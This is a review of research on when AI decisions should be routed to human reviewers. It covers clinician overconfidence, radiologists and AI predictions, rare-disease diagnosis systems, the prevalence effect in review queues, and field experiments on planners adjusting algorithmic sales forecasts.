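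Overconfidence is a problem for an organisation that relies on stated confidence, whatever the cause. In the example with the careless doctor, a diagnosis marked 90% has only an 86% chance of being right. Chance differences between quizzes matter less, because they would disappear on the next batch of cases. The difference between random and chosen questions could matter most, since a review queue is not a random sample of cases. If a trigger picks cases in which the usual signs mislead people as well as the AI, reviewers will be overconfident for the same reason as people answering trick questions. But an X-ray that is only unfamiliar to the AI may not mislead a radiologist.

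A study of headaches provides stronger evidence that doctors are overconfident. In *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) gave 52 French doctors 60 written cases and asked whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. The doctors were right 78.6% of the time, but their average confidence was 87.5%. At that accuracy, the artefacts that Juslin and colleagues describe should produce slight underconfidence, so they cannot easily explain overconfidence of about nine percentage points.

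The doctors did worst when a patient had exactly one warning sign, such as fever or a stiff neck. They were right about 58% of the time on the typical case with one sign, compared with about 87% when there were no warning signs or at least two. Their average confidence did not clearly differ between these groups. The researchers had set the number of warning signs in advance, so random variation in the doctors' scores did not determine which cases counted as hard. However, the cases were written descriptions, and half were urgent, which is unlikely to match an ordinary clinic.

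The doctors' confidence contained some information, since it was about four points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. But when they missed an urgent case, they were still 84% confident on average. A hospital that arranges a second opinion only when doctors feel unsure would probably miss many of these errors.

Asking people how difficult a case seemed might work better than asking how confident they are. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a study of facial melanoma, accuracy seemed to follow participants' ratings of difficulty more than their confidence. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), junior doctors rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than the ones they got right. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, found that on difficult tasks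 people overestimate their own performance but also believe they are doing worse than others, so an overconfident doctor might still agree to have a colleague review the case.

### People and AI outside the training data

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) left a group of cases out of an AI's training data to test whether people improve accuracy more on novel cases than on familiar ones. In the first task, the AI predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and in the second, whether they would reoffend within two years. For both, the researchers trained the AI only on defendants above about 25, then tested it on younger ones too. In the third task, the AI identified a person's profession from a short biography, and the novel biographies were shorter than any in training.

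The participants were online workers who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows the accuracy of those who had no help from the AI. In the two tasks about defendants, random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
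| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI's lead over the workers shrank on unfamiliar cases in every task, consistent with the argument for a novelty trigger, but the AI remained more accurate in two of the three. Replacing its answers with the workers' answers in 1,000 unfamiliar cases would prevent nine errors in the first task but add 16 in the second and 82 in the third. Selecting cases for review by novelty would therefore work better than selecting them at random, but in the second and third tasks, reviewing none would lead to fewer errors still.

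People also did about five points worse on the younger defendants, even though 22-year-olds are familiar to them. The same thing that made these cases harder for the AI may have made them harder for people.

The experiment favoured people in some ways but not others. Liu, Lai and Tan chose the age and length limits that reduced the AI's accuracy the most, and they used a simple classifier that is far weaker than current systems. However, the participants were online workers rather than judges. The correct answer was also always one of the AI's options, so the experiment did not test cases like a pneumothorax shown to a classifier that has no label for it.

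Other participants received the AI's explanations during training, and some also saw its predictions while they worked. No group did significantly better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases. In the task about release terms, people rejected the AI's wrong predictions more often for younger defendants than for older ones, which suggests they noticed some of its mistakes. With help from the AI, they also rejected more of its correct predictions.

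### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Seeing an AI's predictions did not reliably help professionals either. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first published in 2023, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The reference answer came from the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

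The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but hurt performance when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been uncertain, but hurt the performance of those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. So the radiologists' own confidence, whether or not it was well calibrated, was a useful guide to when they needed the AI.

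Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as independent evidence. Suppose half of similar patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 60%. The AI also gives 60%. If the AI reached that figure from separate evidence, the combined probability is 69%. If it relied only on the same shadow, the probability is still 60%, and a radiologist who goes higher has counted the shadow twice.

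A confidence trigger sends radiologists the cases in which seeing the AI's prediction did harm, so a hospital that uses one may do better to hide the prediction from them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division of work, which assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction.

Clinical history, by contrast, made the radiologists' estimates about 4% more accurate on average. Like the broken leg, it is a reason to consult people but not to use a novelty trigger, because the AI had no access to it. The experiment also concentrated on two broad kinds of abnormality that the AI had learned to recognise, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar diseases.

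### Rare diseases and diagnostic puzzles

The best AI systems now outperform doctors in published comparisons on rare diseases that doctors have already described. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a test that Microsoft built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the test, the doctor or AI has to ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that guides a language model through these steps, got 80% of the diagnoses right. Experienced American and British doctors averaged 20%, at a higher cost.

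The doctors were generalists who worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. In a hospital they would have had all of these and would have referred many of the patients to specialists. The comparison therefore exaggerates the AI's lead over the reviewer a hospital would choose for such a case. However, newer models are considerably stronger than those of 2025, and in that respect the comparison understates the lead a current model would have.

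The gap between AI and doctors was narrower in a test of DeepRare, a system that combines language models with more than 40 specialised tools and current medical sources. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, which *Nature* published in February 2026. According to LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection*, five doctors, each with over ten years' experience, received the same information as DeepRare on 163 difficult cases. DeepRare's first choice was right in 64.4% of cases and the doctors' in 54.6%, a difference of about 16 patients.

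DeepRare's first choice was wrong for 58 of the 163 patients, and an average like this does not show how many of those patients the doctors diagnosed correctly. If they recognised most of those patients' diseases, a good trigger could still make a doctor's review very valuable, but no trigger could if they failed on the same patients. Both tests also consist of difficult patients, whereas a clinic sees a few of them among hundreds of ordinary ones. People tend to miss what they rarely encounter in such a mix, and an AI that is quick to suggest rare diseases could cause many false alarms.

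Whether a case is novel to an AI system also depends on what the system can look up. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on diagnostic cases often got worse on unfamiliar groups of patients, including one with rare diseases. They seemed to have memorised links between symptoms and diseases. A system that had learned to look up similar past cases did better. Such a system can look up a disease that is absent from its training data, so a novelty score based on that data would escalate patients whom the AI can diagnose.

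### Cases that are new to everyone

None of these comparisons covers a disease that nobody has described. DeepRare ranks diseases from a list of 3,134, as *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains, so it cannot name one that is missing from the list. The journal's puzzles all have established answers. The comparisons show that AI can beat doctors at finding a rare disease in the existing literature, where wide reading helps. Doctors and AI might both do badly with the first patients who have a new infection.

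Such cases are hard to study because an experiment needs a correct answer to score against. Leaving a known disease out of the AI's training data would not help, because the doctors would still know it. Researchers would have to record the opinions of doctors and AI systems on patients without a diagnosis, then wait for the answer. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for such patients, would be a natural place to try this. It contributed to *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026).

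The scoring would also have to change. When a disease has not yet been named, the most useful answer is that no known disease fits, but a test that counts correct diagnoses gives no credit for that answer. A reviewer who confidently names the closest known disease may end a search that would have stayed open if they had admitted they were baffled.

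## Experiments on reviewers: how a selected queue changes their decisions

Learning to defer and replays of past cases both assume that a reviewer judges a case the same way regardless of which trigger selected it. Researchers have tested this assumption by changing the mix of cases or what reviewers know about them, and it often fails.

### The prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

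Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested for the same effect in breast screening. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

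| Setting | Mammograms with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms among healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the cancers in the clinic, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but it fits the usual explanation that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. This is often sensible. Suppose a faint mark is nine times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. If half the women have cancer, a woman with the mark has a 90% chance of having cancer. If 1% do, her chance is about 8%. In screening, however, a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

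The clinic and the laboratory had different shares of cancers, but the laboratory readers also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

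A trigger for review changes the proportion of cases in the reviewer's queue that contain an error or disease. Suppose 10,000 mammograms include 50 cancers, and a trigger selects 200 mammograms that include 40 of them. The share with cancer rises from 0.5% to 20%, so radiologists would probably miss fewer of these cancers than their past results on unselected mammograms suggest, but raise more false alarms. A novelty trigger may not have this benefit. If nearly everything it flags is harmless, such as an image from a new machine, reviewers may come to expect nothing wrong and overlook the occasional new disease.

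### Lopsided queues

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined whether routing methods send people too many cases of one kind, and whether this changes people's answers. They compared three methods. One escalates the cases with the lowest AI confidence, another compares the AI's confidence with the person's predicted accuracy, and the third is a recent form of learning to defer.

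The first experiments used classifiers that check chest X-rays for pneumothorax. The rarer of the two classes made up only 3.2% of the training images. At a 10% review budget, the three methods sent people 48%, 46% and 38% of the X-rays in that class, whereas random selection would send 10%. If a hospital had 32 such X-rays among 1,000, a review queue of 100 would include 12 to 15 of them, and the other 85 to 88 would be from the common class.

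The researchers then removed training examples of one class from three other datasets. The table shows how that class's share of the review queue changed, again at a 10% budget.

| Material | Confidence | Comparison with predicted human accuracy | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy images, two classes | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% | 51% → 90% |
| Tweets, three classes | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% | 47% → 93% |
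| Everyday photographs, ten classes | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% | 6% → 30% |

A novelty trigger, which Pesenti and colleagues did not test, could skew a queue in the same way, because cases from a class with few training examples also tend to look unfamiliar.

To see how people respond to such a queue, the researchers recruited 300 people online and kept the results of the 226 who stayed on the task. Each participant sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth galaxies, which fade evenly from the centre, and non-smooth ones, which have features such as spiral arms. The researchers drew the images from those the learning-to-defer method had escalated, and told participants in the instructions that an AI had passed them on. One group's queue had 75 galaxies of each kind, another's had 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth, and a third's had the reverse.

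Participants did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced queue but 62% when smooth galaxies were the majority. They classified 79% correctly when smooth galaxies were the minority, though the difference from the balanced queue could be due to chance. For non-smooth galaxies, the odds of a right answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) were 1.9 times as high in the balanced queue as in the queue where they were the majority. The common kind made up nine tenths of each lopsided queue, so accuracy across all 150 images was 65% or 66% in those queues, compared with 75% in the balanced queue.

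The participants in the galaxy study leaned towards the rare answer. At 62% accuracy, a participant labels about 51 of the 135 smooth galaxies "non-smooth", although only 15 galaxies in the queue are non-smooth. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which radiologists who expect few cancers lean towards the common answer, "no cancer", and so miss cancers.

Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is a "test-taker's effect". A student who has answered B five times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may start to doubt the sixth B, because exam answers usually vary. In the lopsided queues, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical answers were wrong more often than those who changed after a short run. Accuracy did not fall this way in the balanced queue.

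However, the same pattern could appear even if participants ignored runs. When most galaxies are smooth, long runs are mostly runs of "smooth", so a change after a long run is mostly a change to the rare answer, which is usually wrong. A change after a short run is more often a return to "smooth", which is usually right.

Reviewers' expectations about the mix of cases might explain both the mammography and the galaxy results. Radiologists know from experience that cancer is rare, while the participants in the galaxy experiment knew nothing about the mix and may have assumed an even split. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning reviewers that a queue may be lopsided, but they have not tested this. The tasks also differ in that a radiologist can miss a tumour by ending the search too early, whereas the galaxy is always in the centre of the image.

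The participants were laypeople with only brief instructions, and experts may be less sensitive to the mix. They also received no feedback, so they could not learn that they were calling too many smooth galaxies non-smooth. To keep the comparison clean, the researchers removed poor images, unusual viewing angles and galaxies with atypical features. A novelty trigger would probably select many of the images they removed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people judge truly unfamiliar cases.

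### Telling reviewers that the AI has deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested what reviewers should be told about an escalated case. The study used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal because wind or heat set off the camera. The system escalated about 1% of images, which would cut the number people check in a month from 109,000 to about 1,000.

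The researchers showed 198 online participants 80 of the escalated images, half of which the AI had classified wrongly. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they were given no message, and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred. Seeing the AI's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Showing the AI's prediction alone lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on images the AI had misjudged and raised it by 5.1 points on the others. Without seeing the predictions, participants agreed with the AI on 70% of the images it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so wrong predictions could change more of their answers. The radiologists described earlier also did worse when they saw uncertain AI predictions.

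Bondi and colleagues think the message about deferral made people concentrate harder. But in their experiment it appeared on only half the images. In a real review queue it would apply to every case, and reviewers might soon stop noticing it. The researchers also doubt that the results would hold for other data or for reviewers with more expertise.

In a similar experiment, telling people about the deferral made no difference. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) had 196 participants identify objects in distorted photographs. Their system deferred an image to a person when it predicted that the person was more likely than the AI to identify it correctly.

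| Participants' images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Escalated, and participants knew | 84.5% |
| Escalated, but participants did not know | 83.7% |
| Random | 67.1% |

The AI would have got only 60% of the escalated images right. Accuracy on all images rose from 75.8% for the AI alone to 80.0% for the AI and people together, which implies that the system escalated about one image in six. Participants given the escalated images felt more capable, and Hemmer and colleagues argue that this confidence improved their performance. But the system had chosen images that people find easy, which would make participants both more accurate and more confident. The 17-point advantage over random images therefore doesn't show that people became better at judging any given image.

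Clinicians missed more treatments after seeing a message that an AI model had deferred to them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a combination of these or none of them, and an AI rated the likelihood of each condition. For one group of clinicians, the system hid all its wrong ratings and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

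| What clinicians saw | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's ratings, mostly wrong | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 42% | 41% |

These figures cover only the conditions whose ratings the system would withhold. Hiding the wrong ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing rating as a hint that the condition was absent, although they had to tick a box confirming that a missing rating did not mean this. The ratings they could still see may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions, which would not happen if the system escalated the whole case. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool but by only two among those who had, so familiarity may help. But the cases without AI always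 came first, so tiredness could account for some of the change.

Reviewers were not told in any of these experiments whether low confidence, novelty or high stakes had triggered the review. A radiologist who read "the AI was unsure between pneumonia and no findings" would have a specific question to answer, while one who read "this X-ray is unlike the training data" would have reason to look for something outside the usual list. The second message seems more useful for a pneumothorax, but it might also cause false alarms on X-rays that are unusual for harmless reasons.

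### Keeping confident answers away from reviewers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines which cases people should see. About 1,500 online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that GPT-4o gave to each statement being true. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had no web access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities on the same collection of statements.

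When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it. Participants put too much weight on their own judgement, even though they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%.

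In a second experiment, the researchers compared five arrangements. The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time.

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Its probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three broad levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides where confident, people decide the rest | Nothing about the individual statement | 74.7% |
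| AI decides where confident, people decide the rest | Its probability | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points when people could see its probability. Showing them the probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. An organisation could therefore hide the AI's answer from reviewers with little loss of accuracy. These results support a confidence trigger where the AI is well calibrated, as it was here, but such a trigger does not help with confident errors such as the mislabelled pneumothorax.

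The advantage of involving people also shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and relevant passages avoided this, and gave the best results when the system combined their answers with the AI's. So the AI can help with an escalated case by finding evidence, even if reviewers do better without seeing its verdict.

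### Lost practice

Reviewers' accuracy may also change over months as AI becomes part of their work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during an examination. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

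A fall of six percentage points would mean doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. But this was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before. Even if the AI did cause it, three months is a short time to lose a skill. Doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the highlights, a habit they could perhaps unlearn quickly.

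The AI in this study assisted doctors rather than taking cases away from them. A review trigger gives doctors less practice on the kinds of cases the AI keeps and more on the kinds it escalates, and the study cannot show the net effect on their skill. Radiologists who rarely see an ordinary X-ray might become worse at recognising what is normal, or they might improve from seeing more difficult cases. The study still gives hospitals a reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, since records from before the AI was introduced may overstate their current accuracy.

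### Adding known cases to the queue

An organisation can change a queue by adding cases whose answers it already knows. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

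In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers scattered another 50 displays through the task, all with a T and all followed by feedback, which raised the overall share with a T to 25%. These students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, and false alarms remained rare. The other students got the extra displays in bursts, which worked about as well.

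Further experiments suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone. The fact-checking experiment also gives some reason to doubt that feedback is enough, because participants still gave their own judgement too much weight even though Agarwal and colleagues showed them the correct answer after every statement.

Airports already test screeners with known cases. Their scanners sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, and tell screeners who spot it that it was a test. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not help readers detect more cancers than having two people check each scan.

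Which cases to add depends on how the queue is skewed. If it contains very few real errors, adding known errors could keep reviewers alert. If most of its cases belong to one class, adding ordinary cases from other classes could restore the balance, and the galaxy experiment suggests this might improve accuracy. But Pesenti and colleagues balanced their queue with other escalated images, not ordinary ones. Adding many healthy patients' scans to a cancer queue could also backfire by making cancer rare again.

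Known cases take up part of the review budget. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases and 100 reviews, using 20 reviews for known cases would leave 20 novel cases unreviewed and reduce the gain by 3. Reviewers could make up for this by reducing their error rate on the 40 high-stakes cases from 3% to about 2.6%. If the known cases improved only reviewers' work on the remaining 40 novel cases, the error rate there would have to fall from 15% to 7.5%.

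Reviewers' performance on novel cases is also the hardest to improve by adding examples to the queue. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. A hospital can add known examples of pneumothorax to a radiologist's queue, but it has no examples of a disease nobody has seen before.

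## Field evidence from company forecasting: when overriding the algorithm helps

Researchers have been able to check millions of sales forecasts, including some for newly launched products, because they can soon compare them with actual sales. Several companies have also run experiments that randomly assigned where people could intervene.

### Forecasting support systems and forecast value added

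In a forecasting support system, an algorithm predicts demand for each product, mostly from past sales. A company's planners can then raise or lower the figure for a promotion, a competitor's price cut or anything else they think the algorithm has missed. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes how much the rate of adjustment varies between companies. Planners at a food manufacturer adjusted 91% of forecasts, while four planners at a retailer adjusted about 8% of the more than 26,000 they handled each week. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

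Forecast value added is the algorithm's error minus the planner's error, usually as a percentage of actual sales. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 tubs of ice cream, and a planner who knows about a promotion raises this to 130. If the shop sells 125, the algorithm's error is 25/125, or 20%, and the planner's is 5/125, or 4%, so the forecast value added is 16 percentage points. If the shop sells only 105, the errors are 5% and 24%, and the forecast value added is −19 points.

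The planner was 20 tubs closer in one case and 20 tubs further off in the other, yet the average is −1.5 points. A miss of the same size is a larger percentage error when sales are low, so this measure penalises forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low.

The measure also ignores stakes. An empty shelf may cost a shop more than a few unsold tubs. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite a survey in which 64% of forecasters considered forecasting too little the more expensive mistake. In their own experiment, the 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, tended to forecast too much during promotions when the company had a high target for keeping products in stock. Companies normally allow for that target later, when they decide how much spare stock to hold, so a planner who also builds it into the forecast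 counts the same stakes twice.

### What the large datasets show

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with the actual outcomes. Human adjustments improved accuracy on average in three companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. They were also more often in the wrong direction, a difference that the quirk in percentage errors cannot explain.

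The result for large adjustments fits the broken-leg argument, because a planner who knows a decisive fact has reason to make a large change. But a later and larger analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. One possible cue, which Fildes and Goodwin mention elsewhere, is a large error in the previous forecast. If rain halves ice cream sales one week, a planner may cut the next week's forecast even though the rain has stopped.

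Results also varied widely between companies. Fahimnia and colleagues report that the rate of improvement ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets, so the pooled average is a poor guide to how well any one company's planners can do.

Planners did no better with a modern AI system, on average adding nothing to its accuracy. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied 30 million forecasts from a large European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day. Price, freshness and discounts strongly influenced which forecasts planners adjusted. Large increases were common and often wrong, while large cuts were rarer and more accurate.

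*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the researchers' university, KLU, adds that planners adjusted about 5% of the forecasts and half of these changes helped. Planners often corrected for weather or a discount that the AI's forecast already included, much as the radiologists described earlier counted the same shadow twice. But the success rate rose above 70% in certain cases where planners had information unavailable to the AI, such as a local event or a competitor's plans.

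Downward adjustments may look more accurate than they are if a company records sales rather than demand. Suppose a planner cuts a forecast from 100 to 60, so the shop stocks only 60. If 90 customers want the product, the shop sells 60 and the planner's forecast looks perfect.

### Promotions

Promotions are the most common reason to think that a planner has information the algorithm lacks. *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (Trapero Arenas, Pedregal and colleagues, 2013) examined weekly data from a manufacturer whose basic forecasts used only past sales. Planners' adjustments could improve these forecasts during promotions, but not consistently. Statistical models that learned from past promotions had lower errors overall, though a hybrid of the two showed that the experts' adjustments still added useful information.

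Much of the planners' apparent advantage came from information that the algorithm lacked but the company could supply. Once the promotion calendar is in the data, a planner has to know something more specific to improve on the algorithm's forecast, such as that this week's display will be next to the tills.

More information doesn't always help the planner, either. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* describes two experiments in which forecasters knew how much promotions raised sales on average, but other facts about the promotion distracted them from that average. If past promotions raised sales by 40%, for instance, an enthusiastic note from the marketing department might lead a planner to expect 80%. Fahimnia and colleagues cite another experiment in which forecasters received statistical forecasts that already included the promotion's effect. This almost eliminated their bias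 and cut their random error by 20%.

### Growth-stage products and new launches

Two field experiments seem to disagree about whether people help with newer products. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer with a tool that recommended which products to remove from which stores. Merchants, who manage the product range, could override the tool and keep a product. For about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool's recommendations in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the other 85%. The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profits on growth-stage products and lowered them on products whose sales had levelled off or were declining.

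Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found almost the opposite. They worked with a consumer goods manufacturer that supplies a large Chinese online retailer, and randomly assigned 1,888 products to three groups. The AI alone forecast 873 products. People could intervene at the two main steps of the forecasting process for another 746, and took part in all six steps for the remaining 269. The researchers limited the size of the last group because it meant much more work for the 15 forecasters.

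The table shows the average forecast error after adjusting for differences such as price and product category. "New" means launched less than six months earlier.

| Products and forecast horizon | AI alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks | 159% | 135% | 78% |

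Full human involvement more than doubled the forecast error for new products at both two and 13 weeks, and halved it for established products at 13 weeks. Light involvement worked best for established products at two weeks. For new products, the differences between light involvement and none could be due to chance. Revilla and colleagues suggest that people see patterns in noise when a product has little sales history. They also suggest that people forecasting further ahead from a long history pay more attention to the long-term average and can use what they know about the product's life cycle.

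The description of the 13-week measure is ambiguous. It may be the ratio of forecast to actual demand, in which case 100% would mean a perfect forecast rather than a terrible one. On that reading, full involvement would still look best for established products, at 22 percentage points from perfect, and worst for new ones.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers analysed only the last of the experiment's 50 weeks, which fell in April 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. About 27% of the products were new. If each group had a similar share, the figures for full involvement with new products are based on about 70 products in one unusual week.

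### A newer experiment with car parts

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the most recent of these experiments, in which a spare parts chain let merchants change the forecasts its inventory algorithm used. This raised profits by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the algorithm alone. The results may differ from those of the 2020 experiment partly because merchants there overruled the algorithm's recommendations instead of changing its inputs, though neither experiment compared the two approaches directly.

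The data covered 17,476 products, of which 521 were in the growth stage. Merchants reduced the average squared error per store from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth-stage products. For established products, the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. However, the growth-stage result is based on few products. Judging from the shares that Kesavan and colleagues report, the group with no human input contained only about 75 growth-stage products.

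They also work out when an adjustment improves accuracy. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the new error is:

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

The middle term is the noise that any change adds. The last term is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Leaving aside any average bias, the change helps only if this second effect outweighs the noise:

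Cov(ε, η) < −½ Var(η)

Suppose the algorithm's forecast is 10 units too high half the time and 10 too low the other half, and a merchant changes every forecast by 10. A change in the right direction cuts the squared error from 100 to 0, while a change in the wrong direction doubles the error to 20 and raises the squared error to 400. The merchant therefore has to get the direction right more than 75% of the time to lower the average squared error. A merchant who is right 70% of the time does better than chance but still raises the average from 100 to 120.

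In the experiment, merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770. The changes shifted the average forecast by only 0.32 units, so the improvement came from adjusting particular forecasts rather than moving all of them up or down. This is better evidence of useful knowledge than Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found in their six datasets, but it does not show where the knowledge came from. A merchant may have heard something from a supplier, or may have noticed that the algorithm was slow to follow rising sales.

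Small adjustments have a poor record even though, by the formula, they need less accuracy to break even. If the merchant in the example changes forecasts by only 4 units, being right 60% of the time is enough. Planners whose small adjustments do harm therefore probably know very little about which way the algorithm is wrong.

### Stakes as a trigger for review

The same experiment gives the clearest field evidence for routing by stakes. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by gross margin in the previous year, which is the number of units sold times the margin on each. The top fifth accounted for about 97% of the profit gain from merchants' involvement. Merchants made forecasts more accurate only for the half of products with higher margins.

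For products between the 10th and 40th percentiles, involving merchants reduced profits, even before counting the cost of their time. The company knew the previous year's margins in advance, so it could have used them to decide when to involve merchants.

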